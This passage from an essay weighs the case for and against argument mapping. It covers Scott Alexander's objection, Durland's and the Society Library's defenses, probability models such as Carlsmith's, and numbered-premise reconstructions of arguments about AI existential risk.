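Others thought mapping was unnecessary because people already had alternatives that met the same need. Specialists have review articles, such as Saygin, Cicekli and Akman's on the Turing test. Forum users can use double crux to find the source of a disagreement. Newcomers can ask a chatbot for objections to a claim and then ask follow-up questions.

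Each substitute replaces only part of what a map provides. Double crux helps the two people in the conversation but usually leaves no record for anyone else. A chatbot can supply a plausible reply to Grace, but a person who wants to know what her critics actually said still has to check. Chatbots arrived too late to explain why Horn's maps, Arbital and the 2019 diagram were little used, though they may well reduce demand for hand-built maps in future.

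### Alexander's objection

The most general case against mapping comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and gives grants. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, he says he always turns down applications to map arguments or "solve debate" because he has seen about a dozen such projects fail.

His example is a dispute about COVID lockdowns in which someone says that lockdowns hurt the economy. People could argue at length about this, and he thinks the answer is that certain lockdowns hurt certain economic indicators in certain situations. That would not show that lockdowns are bad. To show that, someone would have to estimate the economic damage, every other harm and the benefits of a specific proposal, then compare them using a theory of how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Someone who opposes lockdowns on civil-rights grounds could still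 say that the whole calculation is irrelevant.

Alexander thinks a diagram of premises and conclusions makes a claim like "This lockdown is a bad idea" look as if it either follows or does not, when it can be more or less probable. Adding more boxes improves the diagram but does not fix this. People who use the format then learn to attack one link and declare victory. He adds that real disagreements seldom depend on a false fact, because most people who are shown that a fact is wrong will make the same case on other grounds. They seldom depend on a fallacy either. It may be fallacious to reject a claim because a habitual liar made it, but the liar's record is still useful information.

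He applies this to AI. On a panel about why people disagree over AI risk, the closest the speakers came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust theoretical arguments and start from the observation that things rarely change very fast. A critic could not use a map to show that either group had made a mistake.

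Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two people each begin with a 1% probability of an intelligence explosion, which is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem says that

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The first person thinks the theoretical argument has a strength of 3 and ends with odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%. The second gives it a strength of 50 and ends with 50 to 99, or about 34%. They agree on every claim and on which way it points, so an argument map would show the same boxes and the same arrow for both.

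Both one blogger's experience and the forecasters' collaboration support this part of the objection. The collaboration found much the same split over theoretical arguments, but it did not measure the effect.

Alexander also doubts that anyone wants such tools. He says people on the internet like to take shots at their opponents but don't welcome the arguments that result. A debate platform needs enough users that anyone who wants to argue can soon find a willing opponent, and he thinks few people want to argue at all. He knows of no mechanical change to the format of argument that has caught on in two thousand years. The nearest example he can find is r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people argue in ordinary comments.

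Mapping may reveal bad habits of argument as well as cause them. In an older exchange on LessWrong, a critic of TruthMapper, another mapping site, said it encouraged people to treat a political argument as a deductive proof and attack single steps. The critic later conceded that the site might only be making a common flaw easier to see, and offered to join a trial debate on it and report a change of mind if it went well. The site's defender declined to organise one, finding both TruthMapper and Debategraph too clumsy to use.

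### Durland's case

Durland's article *Complexity Demands Adaptation* is about international relations and conflict research, where scholars can seldom run experiments and so have to deal with one another's counterarguments directly. He thinks paragraphs are a bad place to keep counterarguments, though he does not promise to settle debates. A researcher may never find an important objection because it is buried in a long text or has only circulated informally. One who does find it may misstate it, forget it, run out of space for it, or dismiss it quickly and concentrate on a weaker one. Colleagues cannot easily punish this, because a deliberate omission looks the same as an honest mistake.

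He therefore wants researchers to keep their arguments in a structured system, as they keep their data in a spreadsheet. If a field had a well-known hub of arguments about sanctions, a scholar could no longer claim not to know about an obvious counterexample. He also proposes giving each published paper a second version that can be changed, where critics, including the authors it cites, could attach their replies.

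Much of this holds despite Alexander's objection. A person can record whether anyone has answered Grace's point about faces without deciding how strong the reply is. An undecided funder could use such a record even if the authors on both sides never changed their minds.

Durland makes the same distinction in his *Response to Leverage's research report on "argument mapping"*. Leverage Research had tried mapping in the early 2010s and published a discouraging report in 2020, which people kept referring Durland to. By his account, Leverage looked for gains of 10 to 100 times for groups trying to reach consensus, relied heavily on formal logic, and chose topics as broad as whether the world needs saving. He thinks even a 10% gain in the productivity of AI policy research would be enormously valuable. He also notes that Leverage left Kialo out of its long list of software, and says he found no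 discussion of the benefits to outside readers, though he admits he half-skimmed the report. If his description is right, Leverage showed that a demanding kind of map did not produce a very large benefit, and the value of a simpler kind is still an open question.

Joyce likewise argues that maps are for onlookers. She compares a map to a trial record, which serves the jury, the appeal court and later students rather than the two lawyers. She lists a city mediator, a senator and OpenAI's policy team among those who have asked the Society Library for help. She is an interested party, since she runs the organisation and mentions that it is looking for funds. She also had the language model Claude rewrite her reply in Alexander's style. Her account of her users is still informative. She says they want a policy, a report or a decision-making model, and the map serves as proof that someone did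 the research. If that is typical, a map could be useful to people who never look at it.

Durland's proposal also has a weakness, because a record of replies is useful only if it is nearly complete. A reader who finds no answer to an objection needs to know that somebody looked for one. Kialo, his main example, depends on whoever happens to contribute. He concedes that current systems cannot analyse arguments automatically and that researchers should test his proposals before promoting them. He also mentions the rule of thumb that if such reforms were good ideas, more people would already be calling for them.

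### Do probability models escape the objection?

A probability model meets one of Alexander's requests, because it can give each claim a probability instead of a tick or a cross. It could store the strengths of 3 and 50 in the example above and show that they account for the whole gap between 3% and 34%. The 2023 model did something similar by letting readers choose how much weight to give outside views. Argument maps can also include degrees. Joyce says the Society Library uses more than twenty kinds of link, including "makes less probable".

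A model cannot show whether 3 or 50 is the right figure. People choose that figure using the same judgment that divided the speakers on the panel, which the model only moves to a more convenient place. The civil-rights objection is also hard to model, because someone who thinks a policy is wrong whatever its consequences is not offering a probability. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers rejected his way of dividing the question, and the 2023 model gives no result for them.

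Carlsmith's model, which used numbers, did much better than the argument maps, but MTAIR's had few users outside the project even though it was designed for numbers from the beginning. This suggests that the maps' lack of degrees was not the main reason people neglected them. The comparison is imperfect because MTAIR's numbers were mostly placeholders, but other differences between the two projects probably mattered more. A reader can remember Carlsmith's six premises and change one of them without software.

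### Numbered premises

Philosophers have long set out arguments as numbered premises with a conclusion, and some of them now do this for AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* takes objections that mostly appear in newspapers, interviews and blog posts and restates them in this form. One is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is doing now:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy, makes companies talk about future risks, and leads politicians to focus on possible future systems.
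2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from dealing with that harm.

The paper then tests the first premise one effect at a time. Investment in generative AI rose sharply, to $25.2 billion, but the paper finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise and offers ChatGPT as a simpler explanation. Even if such talk had caused it, the extra money could support work on both present and future problems. Readers can see which premise each criticism addresses, as they could on an argument map.

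The paper describes the argument as a plausible reconstruction and does not attribute its premises to any particular critic. Horn's team, by contrast, spent a lot of effort finding out who had said what. Reconstruction is much quicker, and those who do it well get credit for it. The paper also picks out three arguments as worth attention and explains every step in the surrounding prose.

The maps' size and their separation from the prose that would have explained them look like greater obstacles than the boxes and arrows themselves. Explicit structure cannot be what put people off, because numbered premises make an argument's structure just as explicit as boxes do. It isn't obvious that diagrams put them off either. Horn's maps have 801 arguments, while the longest list mentioned here has six premises, and a list of 801 premises would also be hard to read. The diagram of Müller and Cannon's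 objection has four boxes and takes seconds to understand. Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, one of Joyce's historical precedents, is arranged as objections and replies, and people have read it as a book for centuries.

Large assessments of AI have also kept to prose. Carina Prunkl, who helped put the distraction argument into numbered form, was a lead writer of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues organised that report into chapters on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Numbered premises are useful for examining one argument closely, but they would be of little help in arranging evidence on everything from cyberattacks to jobs.

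The numbered version of the distraction argument also has the fault that Alexander finds in maps. The paper's question is whether more investment would *necessarily* distract people from present harms. A critic could reply that it need only distract them somewhat, and the question would then be how much. Alexander's objection is a good reason to doubt that a map will settle an argument, but philosophers use numbered arguments anyway, and people readily adopt formats with the same fault when the formats are short, carry their authors' names and fit inside an essay.
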